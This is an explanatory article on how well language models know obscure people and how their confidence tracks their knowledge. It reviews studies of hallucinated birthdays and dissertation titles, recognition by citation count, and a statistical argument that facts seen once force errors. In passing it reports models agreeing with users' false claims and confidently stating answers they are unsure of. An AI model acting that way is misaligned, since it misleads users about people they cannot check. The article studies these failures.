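# Calibrated uncertainty about obscure people in language models

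## Asking a language model about a little-known person

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to look up other people. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words come next. The models contain a lot of information about famous people and very little about almost everyone else, yet they often answer questions about both in the same confident tone. Research on calibrated uncertainty examines how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

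*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author and computer scientist at OpenAI. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The prompt did not tell the model what to write if it did not know, but that hardly excuses giving three different dates.

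They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Kalai actually wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, has a slightly different version in which a single chatbot gave three different wrong titles.

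The wrong titles are plausible. All three are in roughly the right field, and ChatGPT gave the right university and a year that was off by one. The models had evidently learned something about Kalai, or at least about people like him, and filled in the rest.

This evidence comes from a handful of prompts about one man, put to models from the spring of 2025, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But the problem has persisted in later models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Nature* published, opens with an example from November 2025 in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion of the acronym PGGB. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 invented facts slightly more often than the earlier Opus 4.8, despite being more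 accurate overall.

### How a person gets into a model

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text word by word. The sentences in this text aren't labeled as true or false. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of filling in the blank after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are close to random early in training. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its output, so that likelier words get higher probability. Over a vast number of sentences, the model learns grammar, spelling and also facts, because knowing where Einstein was born helps it predict the end of "Einstein was born in".

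Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights alone, without searching or reading a supplied document. It contains no list of people that anyone could consult. OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of the text they learn from is slightly too simple, since the same page describes removing duplicates to reduce the risk that a model repeats its training data. Still, a fact normally enters the weights through many small adjustments, and a fact that recurs in many documents leads to many more. Documentation, the amount of text about a person in the training data, is therefore important.

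After pretraining, a language model mostly just continues text. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will supply a date, because a date follows such words in nearly every document. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, commonly by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. During this stage, the model can learn to say that it does not know. It can also learn new faults. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes a systematic tendency to agree with the user as one product of training on human feedback. For questions about people, this tendency matters most when the question contains a false claim.

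Many assistants can also search the web or read documents before they answer (retrieval). A search would very probably have turned up Kalai's dissertation. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces false answers but do not think it eliminates them. When the search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or admit ignorance, and a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing. Parametric memory also matters in systems that can search. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* that it determines what a model volunteers before any search begins and what it relies on when no search happens.

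### Right, wrong, or no answer

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain. Abstaining means giving no specific answer, such as by saying "I don't know" or asking which Adam Kalai the user means. The answer rate is the share of questions the model answers. Suppose a model is asked for 100 birthdays, gives 60 dates and gets 45 of them right. Its answer rate is 60%, and 15 of its answers are wrong. A second model that gives 100 dates and also gets 45 right has 55 wrong answers, so the number of correct answers alone does not distinguish the two models.

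A hallucination is a plausible, specific and false statement that a model presents as fact. In Kalai's case, "sometime in autumn" would not have been a hallucination, because it is true, though less precise than the answer requested. A guess that the model labels as a guess would not be one either. Some researchers instead apply the word to any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which would include a lucky guess at a birthday. Others separate statements that contradict the user's prompt from statements that contradict the training data or the outside world. Made-up facts about obscure people belong mostly to the second group.

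The three-way division works well for birthdays but less well for biographies. Kalai and colleagues count a reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they concede that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers. ChatGPT's reply about the dissertation, for example, gave the right university, nearly the right year, and an invented title. A reader who checked the university first would have trusted the title more.

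### A laureate, a researcher and a private citizen

A small group of people appear constantly in a language model's training data, while a very large number appear only once or a few times. The long tail is this larger group, together with the many facts that are just as rare. Three useful examples are a Nobel laureate, a mid-career researcher, and a private citizen whose name appeared once in a local newspaper.

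A model has had many chances to learn about the laureate. Encyclopedias, press coverage, lectures and other people's books repeat the same birth date, employer and discovery in many languages and wordings. Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three current commercial models whether they knew the names of 995 people with the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia. The models recognised between 93% and 99% of them.

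Li and Shi use a stricter test that reaches further down the ranking. They gave 36 models a person's name with a short description of their role and field, and asked what the model knew. A separate model judged each reply, giving credit only for a specific, correct fact about that exact person that nobody could guess from the description. A person's recognition score is the share of the 36 models whose replies earned credit. Nobel laureates score above 0.95. Invented people score 0.02 or less, which suggests that the judge rarely credits fluent fabrication.

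Working researchers average 0.40 on the same scale, so around 14 of the 36 models can produce even one real fact about a typical researcher. The panel mixes frontier models with small ones, so the strongest models probably do better. The training data covers such a researcher unevenly. Abstracts, a department page, conference programmes and other people's bibliographies all carry the name next to a topic, but a birth date may appear nowhere. A model could therefore identify the researcher's field and best-known paper, pass the recognition test because of the paper, and still have no information about the birth date.

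The dissertation title is a harder case than the birthday. Scholars advertise their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal page, in a curriculum vitae and in a library record. Kalai and colleagues make this point about publications in general, but note that references have still been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. If that is right, a model may fail to reproduce a title that appears several times in its training data, and users will find it hardest to predict what the model has retained in the middle of the ranking.

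The private citizen's one mention may never reach the model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the obstacles at one company. OpenAI's crawler does not get around paywalls, which many local newspapers have, and it follows website owners' instructions not to use their pages for training. OpenAI then filters for quality, removes duplicates and tries to reduce the amount of personal information. If a 400-word news article gets through, it makes up perhaps 500 of the more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, or less than one part in 20 billion.

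Some of the groups Li and Shi tested are almost as little documented as private citizens, whom the study did not set out to measure. Bronze medallists from China's 2009 national informatics olympiad, who are named in a public list of results, score 0.02, no better than invented people. People credited as authors on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a widely read technical document, score only 0.09. Someone mentioned once in a local paper should expect to score no higher than either group.

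The model has learned almost nothing about this person, but it was trained on huge numbers of obituaries, council minutes and wedding notices. It can therefore produce a birth year, an occupation and two grown children that would be plausible for almost anyone of that name in that town. Kalai and colleagues give obituaries and town meeting notes as typical sources of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, and they prove that such facts put a lower limit on how often a model that has only been pretrained will err.

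### Does confidence fall as fast as knowledge?

The model's knowledge falls steeply from the laureate to the private citizen, and the central question is whether its confidence falls as steeply. Confidence here means the model's probability that its answer is right, which the model may state or researchers may infer from its outputs or internal activity. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated assistant would give the laureate's birthday without hedging. It would describe the researcher's field, perhaps tentatively, but decline to give a birthday. It would say that it does not know the private citizen, or ask for more context.

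The early indications are not encouraging. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work proposing that errors increase steadily as a piece of knowledge becomes less popular, while the model's confidence does not fall in proportion. Popularity is used here as a proxy for documentation, which outsiders can rarely measure directly. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, draws on earlier findings that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in pretraining data. It also finds that models treat non-existent concepts much as they treat rare ones. That work concerns concepts in general, and the results could differ for people, if only because a personal name looks equally ordinary whether or not it appeared in the model's training data.

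A language model's tone is a much weaker sign of uncertainty than a human speaker's. People often slow down, hedge or turn vague when they run out of knowledge, and listeners learn to use this. During pretraining, a model learns grammar, register and the usual form of a biographical sentence, because these follow regular patterns that recur throughout the training text, and it can apply them to any person. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so the model can write an assured sentence that contains an arbitrary date. An exact date also tends to suggest that somebody looked it up, and a wrong answer such as "15-06" looks as exact as the correct one.

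Measurements support this, although not on questions about people. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small open models on ten-option exam questions, and they answered 16% to 29% correctly. The confidence they expressed in words averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and it was 25 to 60 points above the probability they had assigned to the same answers. The overstatement was worst when a model was most uncertain. Larger models are presumably better at this, but Anthropic still found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

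Asking a model how well it knows somebody helps less than one might expect. When Li and Shi asked models which of two names they knew better, the models tended to choose the more famous name, and their choices bore almost no relation to the knowledge each model had demonstrated. This matters little for a laureate, because the user can check the answer in an encyclopedia. But a user who asks about a private citizen usually has nothing to check the answer against, and may have turned to the model for that reason.

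## How often a person is written about, and how much models know

What a model knows about a person depends largely on how much has been written about them, but researchers can seldom measure this, and the quantities they use instead are easy to confuse. For Dante, one such quantity is the number of documents that name him. Another is the smaller number that mention both Dante and Florence, from which a model can learn where he was born. A third is the number of monthly page views his Wikipedia article gets, which reflects how many people are looking him up now. Counts of documents or readers don't measure his importance to literature.

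These quantities usually rise together, so a study can often use one as a stand-in for another, but they can also differ widely. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a famous bridge that thousands of documents mention, though few of them give the year it opened. Something can also be important but little documented. Li and Shi asked their 36 models about tuixue.online, a website that monitored US visa appointments for a peak audience of nearly a million people, and only 14 recognised it. They suggest that users told one another what the site did without passing on its name. Something similar presumably happens to people. A district nurse may matter enormously to a few thousand patients and appear in no text except a clinic's staff list.

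### Counting the documents behind an answer

Most developers keep their training text secret, but a few early models learned from text that anyone could inspect. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied such models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, which let them count the training documents relevant to each answer. They took factual questions from two large collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and identified the main entity in each question and in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence.

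They then ran the training text through an entity linker, a program that identifies which person, place or thing a phrase refers to, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same man. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. A document counted as relevant to a question if it contained both entities.

The count is rough and tends to be too high, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information.

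Even so, accuracy is strongly related to the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting the documents that named the entity in the question and, separately, those that named the answer. Each count predicted accuracy over the whole set of questions, but only because entities with many mentions also tend to appear together more often. When fewer than five documents contained both entities, neither count was related to accuracy. This suggests that having a researcher's name in thousands of bibliographies does nothing to help a model learn their birthday. The questions in these collections are mostly about well-known subjects, though, so applying the result to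 obscure people takes some extrapolation.

The correlation could also arise if questions about rare facts were inherently harder. To test this, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the deletion made little difference.

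This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, with two reservations. First, the deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The comparison covers only questions whose documents were deleted, and a control group of questions whose documents were kept would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. Second, the experiment is most informative about well-documented facts, because the first model's accuracy on rare facts was already so low that it could hardly fall.

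The paper is best known for extrapolating how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. On these questions, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size, and the line accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). Extending it to human accuracy gives a model with more than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) parameters. The paper's introduction, however, gives a quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, as the size needed for competitive accuracy. A quintillion parameters is more than five million times the size of the largest model on the line, so neither figure should be read as a forecast. Both show how slowly accuracy on rare facts rose with size in BLOOM models.

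More data did not look like an easy solution either. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that five times as much text would usually bring only small gains. They also compared five collections of training text and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another crawl of the web would therefore mostly add text about people who are already written about often.

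### Accuracy by popularity

Counting documents takes a lot of computation, and the count can only be estimated when a model's training text is secret. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views instead. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by filling templates with facts from the database Wikidata. The questions cover 16 types of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director.

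GPT-3, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, answered 35% of the questions correctly overall, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities. Two open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000. Larger models scored higher, but most of the gain was on entities whose articles had more than 10,000 views a month.

Even these low scores probably overstate what the models knew. The models answered questions about countries and sports with high accuracy that depended little on popularity, and Mallen and colleagues suggest that they were using clues in the names. A model can often guess a nationality from a surname. Accuracy was lower for occupations, authors and directors, and in larger models it depended much more on popularity. A correct answer about an obscure person is therefore weak evidence of knowledge if the answer is easy to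 guess.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, asked models 18,171 questions, allowed them to answer "unsure", and divided the entities differently. They ranked entities by popularity, measured by votes or views where possible and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works. They then split the ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For people in the film database IMDb, the head contains about 35,000 people, the torso 88,000 and the tail 7.1 million.

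| Model and subject | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all questions | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, films | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4, academics | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), all questions | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |

What counts as "popular" depends heavily on the field. GPT-4 did worse on questions about the most prominent scholars, papers and academic journals than on the tail of all subjects combined. For example, it said the computer scientist Josef Kittler received his doctorate from the University of Surrey, where he made his career. His doctorate is from Cambridge. This mistake is easy to understand if many documents link Kittler to Surrey and few link him to Cambridge.

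Among the questions GPT-4 answered, the share it got wrong rose from 37% for head questions to 46% for tail questions. For Llama 2, that share rose from 65% to 86%. GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 23% of all head questions to 16% of all tail questions only because it answered far fewer of the tail questions.

### What larger models have changed

Mallen and colleagues did not expect models of any practical size to answer many questions about obscure subjects, but more recent models have done better than that suggests. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions and sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity according to which of six reference models, from very small to very large, could answer them. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and newer models were no more accurate than older models of the same size. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered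 67% of the questions in the sixth tier. The best models answered between 22% and 28% in the seventh, although some of those answers were lucky guesses and a few of the questions were too easy for the tier.

The seventh tier includes computer scientists with very few citations. According to Li, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot reliably name the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. Such a researcher still has publications and a university web page, while most people have neither.

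A post on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the scoring in the first version of this study did not match the paper's description, and Li changed the method in response. The dispute was mostly about using the scores to estimate the size of secret models. It probably matters less for the results about researchers, which rely on simple recognition rates.

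Models that fail to produce a rare fact may still have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models store facts from little-read Wikipedia pages at rates close to those for popular pages, but recall them much less reliably. If that is right, some of what the older studies attributed to a lack of capacity was poor recall. Letting a model reason before it answers should then help, and in Li's data it helped modestly. Accuracy rose in 18 of 30 models with a reasoning mode, and the average gain over all 30 was 2.3 points. The gain was largest in the middle tiers and disappeared in the hardest one.

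Both accounts could hold for different people. A model may have stored facts about a moderately known researcher that it cannot easily retrieve, and have stored nothing about someone more obscure. The rare facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* come from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, but anyone with a Wikipedia page is already much better known than most people in the long tail. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to combine model size and topic frequency in one formula for recall. Earlier work had treated them as separate influences.

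### Who models recognise in 2026

PopQA and Head-to-Tail both test particular facts, so a model that can name a person's best-known book but not their birthplace scores zero on a question about the birthplace. Li and Shi designed a recognition test, NameRank, to measure whether a model has anything specific stored about a person at all, so it uses the same open question for everyone and lets the model reply "unknown". They asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, in 54 groups.

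For each entity they prepared a reference answer from sources such as bibliographic records, competition results and encyclopedias. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each reply with the reference and graded only whether the model had recognised the entity. A reply received no credit for repeating information from the question, such as that somebody is a mathematician at MIT, or for giving a fluent biography of someone else with the same name.

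| Group | Recognition | Models out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese mathematics olympiad gold medallists | 0.03 | 1 |
| Authors on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 | 3 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 4 |
| Putnam Fellows (US university mathematics contest) | 0.34 | 12 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 | 14 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 | 20 |
| Originators of named AI methods | 0.65 | 23 |
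| Nobel (physics), Turing and Fields laureates | 0.96–0.98 | 35 |

The "working researchers" in this table have between 500 and 30,000 citations, so they are more prominent than many academics. A new lecturer or doctoral student would probably score lower. Small differences between groups also mean little. Li and Shi tested the prize winners in a separate run, in which a sample of working researchers scored 0.46 and a sample of olympiad medallists 0.19.

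The system-card authors' names became public in connection with the document in August 2025. Models whose training text ended before then recognised 5% of them, and models whose training text ended later recognised 4%. Recognition of the people listed as authors on a technical report on DeepSeek-V3 did rise after publication, from 1% to 12%, but it rose by much more between the same two sets of models for groups of people who had been documented for years. Being on a long list of contributors apparently has almost no effect on whether models recognise someone. Some developers may have removed the system card from their training text, but the result fits the finding of Kandpal and colleagues that a name needs to appear together with a fact, since a list of authors contains hardly any facts about each one.

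The gap between the middle of the table and the barely documented people at the bottom is also wider in newer models. For each additional year of training text, recognition rose by about 0.30 for computer science faculty and 0.24 for working researchers, but by only 0.07 for olympiad medallists and 0.02 for the system-card authors. The newer models also differ in size and in how readily they answer, so the extra text is not the only possible cause.

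### What carries a name into a model

Models tend to know more-cited researchers better. Among 603 working researchers, Li and Shi compared recognition with citations and with the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Average recognition rose from 0.18 in the lowest tenth by h-index to 0.60 in the highest. But each measure alone accounted for only about 22% of the variation in recognition between individuals, and the two together accounted for 28%.

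Li had earlier found a stronger relationship, with citations accounting for about 35% of the variation. Li asked 140 models for the research field of 345 computer scientists and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with each. Recognition averaged 7% for scientists with fewer than 100 citations, 38% for those with 1,000 to 5,000, and 59% for those with more than 10,000. The two results may differ mainly because the studies sampled different people. Li's sample ranges from scientists with almost no citations to some with more than 50,000, and citations can account for more of the variation when their range is wider.

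In both studies, a high citation count appears nearly necessary for a model to recognize a researcher, but not sufficient. In Li's sample, no researcher with fewer than 50 citations reached 15% recognition, and many with more than 10,000 stayed below 25%.

Much of the rest seems to depend on whether a person's name is attached to something with its own name. In Li's sample, researchers connected with a very popular software tool or a dedicated Wikipedia page had recognition of at least 86% regardless of citation count, while others with similar citation counts averaged 34%. A paper's author is typically named in its bibliographic record and in those of the papers that cite it. People write tutorials, documentation and blog posts about a popular tool, and some of these name its creator.

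Li and Shi found that the creation scored higher on NameRank than its creator in seven of ten pairs. Tianshou, an open-source software library, scores 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, scores 0.22. FlashAttention, a method for running language models faster, scores 0.94 and its creator, Tri Dao, scores 0.72. The exceptions include Mira Murati, who was already famous when she founded Thinking Machines Lab and scores 0.78 to the company's 0.17. The pattern is partly due to selection, because a tool has to be well known to be included in such a comparison. A fair test would also include the many tools that few people use.

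They also tested whether adding the tool's name to the question would help a model recall the tool's maker. Across 11 pairs, recognition changed by an average of −0.01. A user who adds "he wrote Tianshou" to a question about Weng probably won't get much more information about him beyond what the user supplied.

Credentials alone do surprisingly little to make a person known to language models. Only about one model in eight recognises a typical gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which selects some of the most talented young mathematicians in the world. Li and Shi examined all 103 medallists from China's 2009 informatics olympiad. Most had recognition scores close to zero, and contest scores within each medal group did not predict recognition. The medallists who were recognised more had done well-documented work later, such as a gold medallist who became a computer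 vision professor at Stanford and has a recognition score of 0.39. The gold medallists with the lowest contest scores and the silver medallists with the highest had similar recognition, which suggests that the colour of the medal itself had little effect, though there were only about ten people on each side of the comparison.

Li and Shi conclude that credentials help when they come with a named work. Their example is people who wrote award-winning papers, who scored 0.53. I would not put much weight on that example, because the working researchers in the same run scored 0.46. People who wrote foundational papers scored 0.45, no better than the working researchers. The evidence is much stronger for people who originated a named method, who scored 0.65.

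In Li's summary, a model's knowledge depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state a particular fact in a usable form and attach it to the right name. Kandpal and colleagues tried to count something close to this, but nobody has measured it directly for commercial models. It explains why the prominence of a place or institution helped models more on questions about names than on questions about founding years. For obscure places and institutions, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right. For prominent ones, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years, because prominence had increased mentions of the name much more than mentions of the year.

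Birthdays are probably like founding years in this respect. A researcher can become quite famous without any document giving their birthday, so a model's detailed knowledge of the research would not indicate whether it knows the birthday.

Some people become known through a single event instead of a career. Li and Shi tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and found that recognition rose from 0.61 for the tenth of events with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 0.95 for the tenth with the most. Peak attention mattered much more than how long attention lasted. They suggest that most of the text about an event appears at its peak and that later readers add little. If the same holds for individuals, one week of national coverage could make a model more likely to recognize a private citizen than years of mentions in a local paper would. However, all of these events had their own Wikipedia articles,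 so even the least viewed were well documented compared with most private people.

### Unequal recognition

Two people who have done similar work can have very different chances of being recognised. Computer science faculty at MIT average 0.79 and those at the University of Michigan 0.62. To check whether this only reflects how much they are cited, Li and Shi compared researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations, and MIT and Berkeley still scored higher than UC San Diego and UC Irvine. They describe this as a comparison at equal citations, but the top of that range is sixty times the bottom, so citations could still explain part of the difference.

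The gap between countries is larger. Faculty in the United States average 0.64, those in China 0.33 and those in India 0.26. Li and Shi attribute this to the greater amount of English text, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials, about research done in America. That is plausible, but these are raw averages, and the figure for China is based on eight people and the figure for India on even fewer. When Li and Shi translated the question into Chinese for 240 entities, no group's recognition changed by more than 0.04, which suggests that the models lack the information in both languages.

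Whether a model recognises a person also depends on their name. Li found that models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames, against 44.6% of researchers with distinctive names, after controlling for citations. This is probably because many people share the common names, so training text about one of them is hard to tell apart from text about the others.

The true effect may be smaller than a factor of two. The citation counts come from OpenAlex, a database of publications that sometimes merges people with the same name. When Li checked a small sample by hand, most of the supposedly famous researchers whom models did not know had been credited with somebody else's citations. Such errors should be most frequent for common names, and would make these researchers look more prominent than they are and the models' failure to recognise them look worse.

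Li and Shi also report that, among computer science faculty, people with typically male first names score 0.085 higher than people with typically female ones. In two other groups of researchers, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The program that inferred gender from first names could not classify most East Asian names, so the comparison mostly leaves those researchers out. The comparison also cannot separate bias in the training text from differences in seniority or field.

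Not every study finds this kind of inequality. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked several models to recommend papers and scholars. The models favoured recent, highly cited papers and those with many authors, but there was no evidence that they disproportionately recommended scholars who were male, white or from developed countries. This does not really contradict the NameRank results, because a model asked for recommendations can choose the people it has the most information about, who are mostly prominent people of every background. The disadvantage that Li and Shi describe affects less prominent people whom a user asks about by name.

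### How far to trust the judge and the popularity measures

The recognition scores depend on the judgement of another language model, Gemini. Li and Shi had two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, rejudge a sample of 538 replies. All three judges ranked the groups in the same order. Gemini and Claude agreed on 94% of the replies, but GPT-5.1 was much stricter.

| Group | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini |
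|---|---|---|---|
| Authors on the GPT-5 system card | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Olympiad gold medallists | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Working researchers | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Named AI methods | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Under the stricter judge, recognition of named methods falls by about a fifth, and recognition of working researchers by more than half. Li and Shi describe the difference as a fairly uniform shift that leaves their findings intact, but it is far from uniform in proportion. The order of the groups stays the same, so it is safe to say that models know less about a typical researcher than about a typical professor of computer science. But the number of models judged to know something about that researcher drops from 14 out of 36 to six or seven under the stricter judge.

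The rules also differ between groups. The judge could use its own knowledge to credit facts missing from the reference answer. For competition medallists, fellowship holders and authors of minor papers, it could do this only for major, widely documented achievements. The restriction is sensible, because a judge with little knowledge of these people might otherwise approve invented details. But it makes the test somewhat harder for the groups that score lowest, which could explain part of the gap between medallists and researchers.

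NameRank and the earlier study also do not independently confirm each other, because Bojie Li is an author of both and both used Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the judge. Li's own name is among those tested, with a score of 0.22. A study by another group, using human judges and its own list of people, would add more than a further study by the same authors.

A low score can also come from caution. Li gives no credit for an abstention, so a model that knows a fact but declines to state it scores the same as one that does not know it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 73% of Li's questions correctly, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered only 51%. On one of the harder tiers, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 15% to 85%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge. Some of the apparent ignorance about obscure people in these studies must therefore be reluctance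 to answer, and accuracy alone cannot show how much.

Popularity measures often do not exist for obscure people. Two thirds of the entities in NameRank, and 92% of the working researchers, have no English Wikipedia article. For people who do have one, page views correlate strongly with recognition among actors (0.83) and athletes (0.86), but weakly among computer science faculty (0.11) and working researchers (0.05). Page views measure current interest in a person, whereas a model learns from text that has accumulated over decades.

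This limits what we can learn from PopQA about people outside Wikipedia. Even its least popular entities are recorded in a public database. A private citizen usually has no page views or citations, so the only useful measure would be the number of training documents that mention the person together with the fact in question. For most commercial models, only the developer could count these.

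## Why facts seen once lead to errors

One statistical argument shows that a pretrained model will make false statements even if its training text contains no errors, and that the rate of false statements depends on how many facts appear in that text exactly once. The argument does not require counting the training documents about any particular person.

### Turing's missing-mass estimate

The argument begins with an estimate by the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 birthday notices, of which 800 are about fifty well-known people and 200 are about people who appear only once. Turing's method estimates the chance that the next notice will be about someone new to the archive as the share of notices whose subject appears exactly once, which here is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

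An archive can be used to estimate how likely the next notice is to be about someone not yet in it. Suppose that 200 of an archive's 1,000 notices are each about a person whom none of the other 999 mention. If all the notices come independently from the same source, the latest one is as likely as any other to be among those 200, so there was about a 20% chance that it would introduce somebody new. The chance for the next notice is almost the same.

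The missing mass is the probability that the next observation will be something unseen. Turing's estimate of it works no matter how the notices are spread over people, and it becomes more precise as the archive grows. With an archive of a million notices, the estimate is within about half a percentage point of the missing mass with 95% probability, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof.

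The 20% is a share of notices. The share of people who appear only once is 80%, or 200 of the 250 in the archive. Kalai and colleagues sometimes loosely describe the first kind of figure as the share of facts that appear once, which is easy to misread as the 80%.

The number of people who appear once in the training data matters because it indicates how often a question will concern somebody who never appears there. In the argument, a model could memorise the birthdays of all 200 people who appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it will get wrong.

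### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. They studied a model that writes statements without a prompt, and they considered facts typical of social media posts, such as who ate what, when, where and why. Such facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work out from the other posts whether a new one is true. Their argument gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules.

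They assume that the training text contains only true statements, that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, and that every statement missing from the text is equally likely to be true.

Suppose half the posts in the training text contain a fact that appears nowhere else. By Turing's estimate, about half of future posts will also contain something new. A model calibrated to this text has to give new statements about the same total probability, so about half of what it writes will be new. Nearly all possible new statements are false, and the training text gives no basis for separating them from the true ones, so about half of the model's statements will be false. In general, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once (which Kalai and Vempala call monofacts) minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small.

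Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They found that, under essentially the same assumptions, any model that assigns some probability to statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, and that more training data alone does not prevent this. A badly calibrated model can therefore avoid hallucination only if it generates no statements outside its training data.

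Their account also defines truth narrowly. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement about a private citizen who never appears there counts as a hallucination.

### A bound that allows questions and abstentions

Kalai and colleagues extended the 2024 theorem to cover users' questions about particular people and a chatbot's option to decline to answer. In their version, each question has a list of possible answers, of which one is right. Every answer on the list is equally likely to be the right one, and the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. This is their formal definition of arbitrary facts. Each training example pairs a question with either its right answer or an abstention. Birthdays in a fixed format fit this setup well, with one right date and 364 wrong ones.

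A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples. With at least 99% probability, any training method produces a model whose error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the set of wrong answers to a question, and min|E| is the size of the smallest such set. The term with N accounts for randomness in which examples end up in the training data.

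The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is based on the pairs of question and answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E|, which is 1 in 364 for birthdays. δ is the difference between how often these pairs occur in the source of the training data and how often the model produces them.

Pretraining should make δ small. The training objective penalises a model for giving low probability to text in the training data. If the model produced these pairs too rarely or too often, scaling their probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, and training would normally make such an easy improvement.

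### The bound for birthdays

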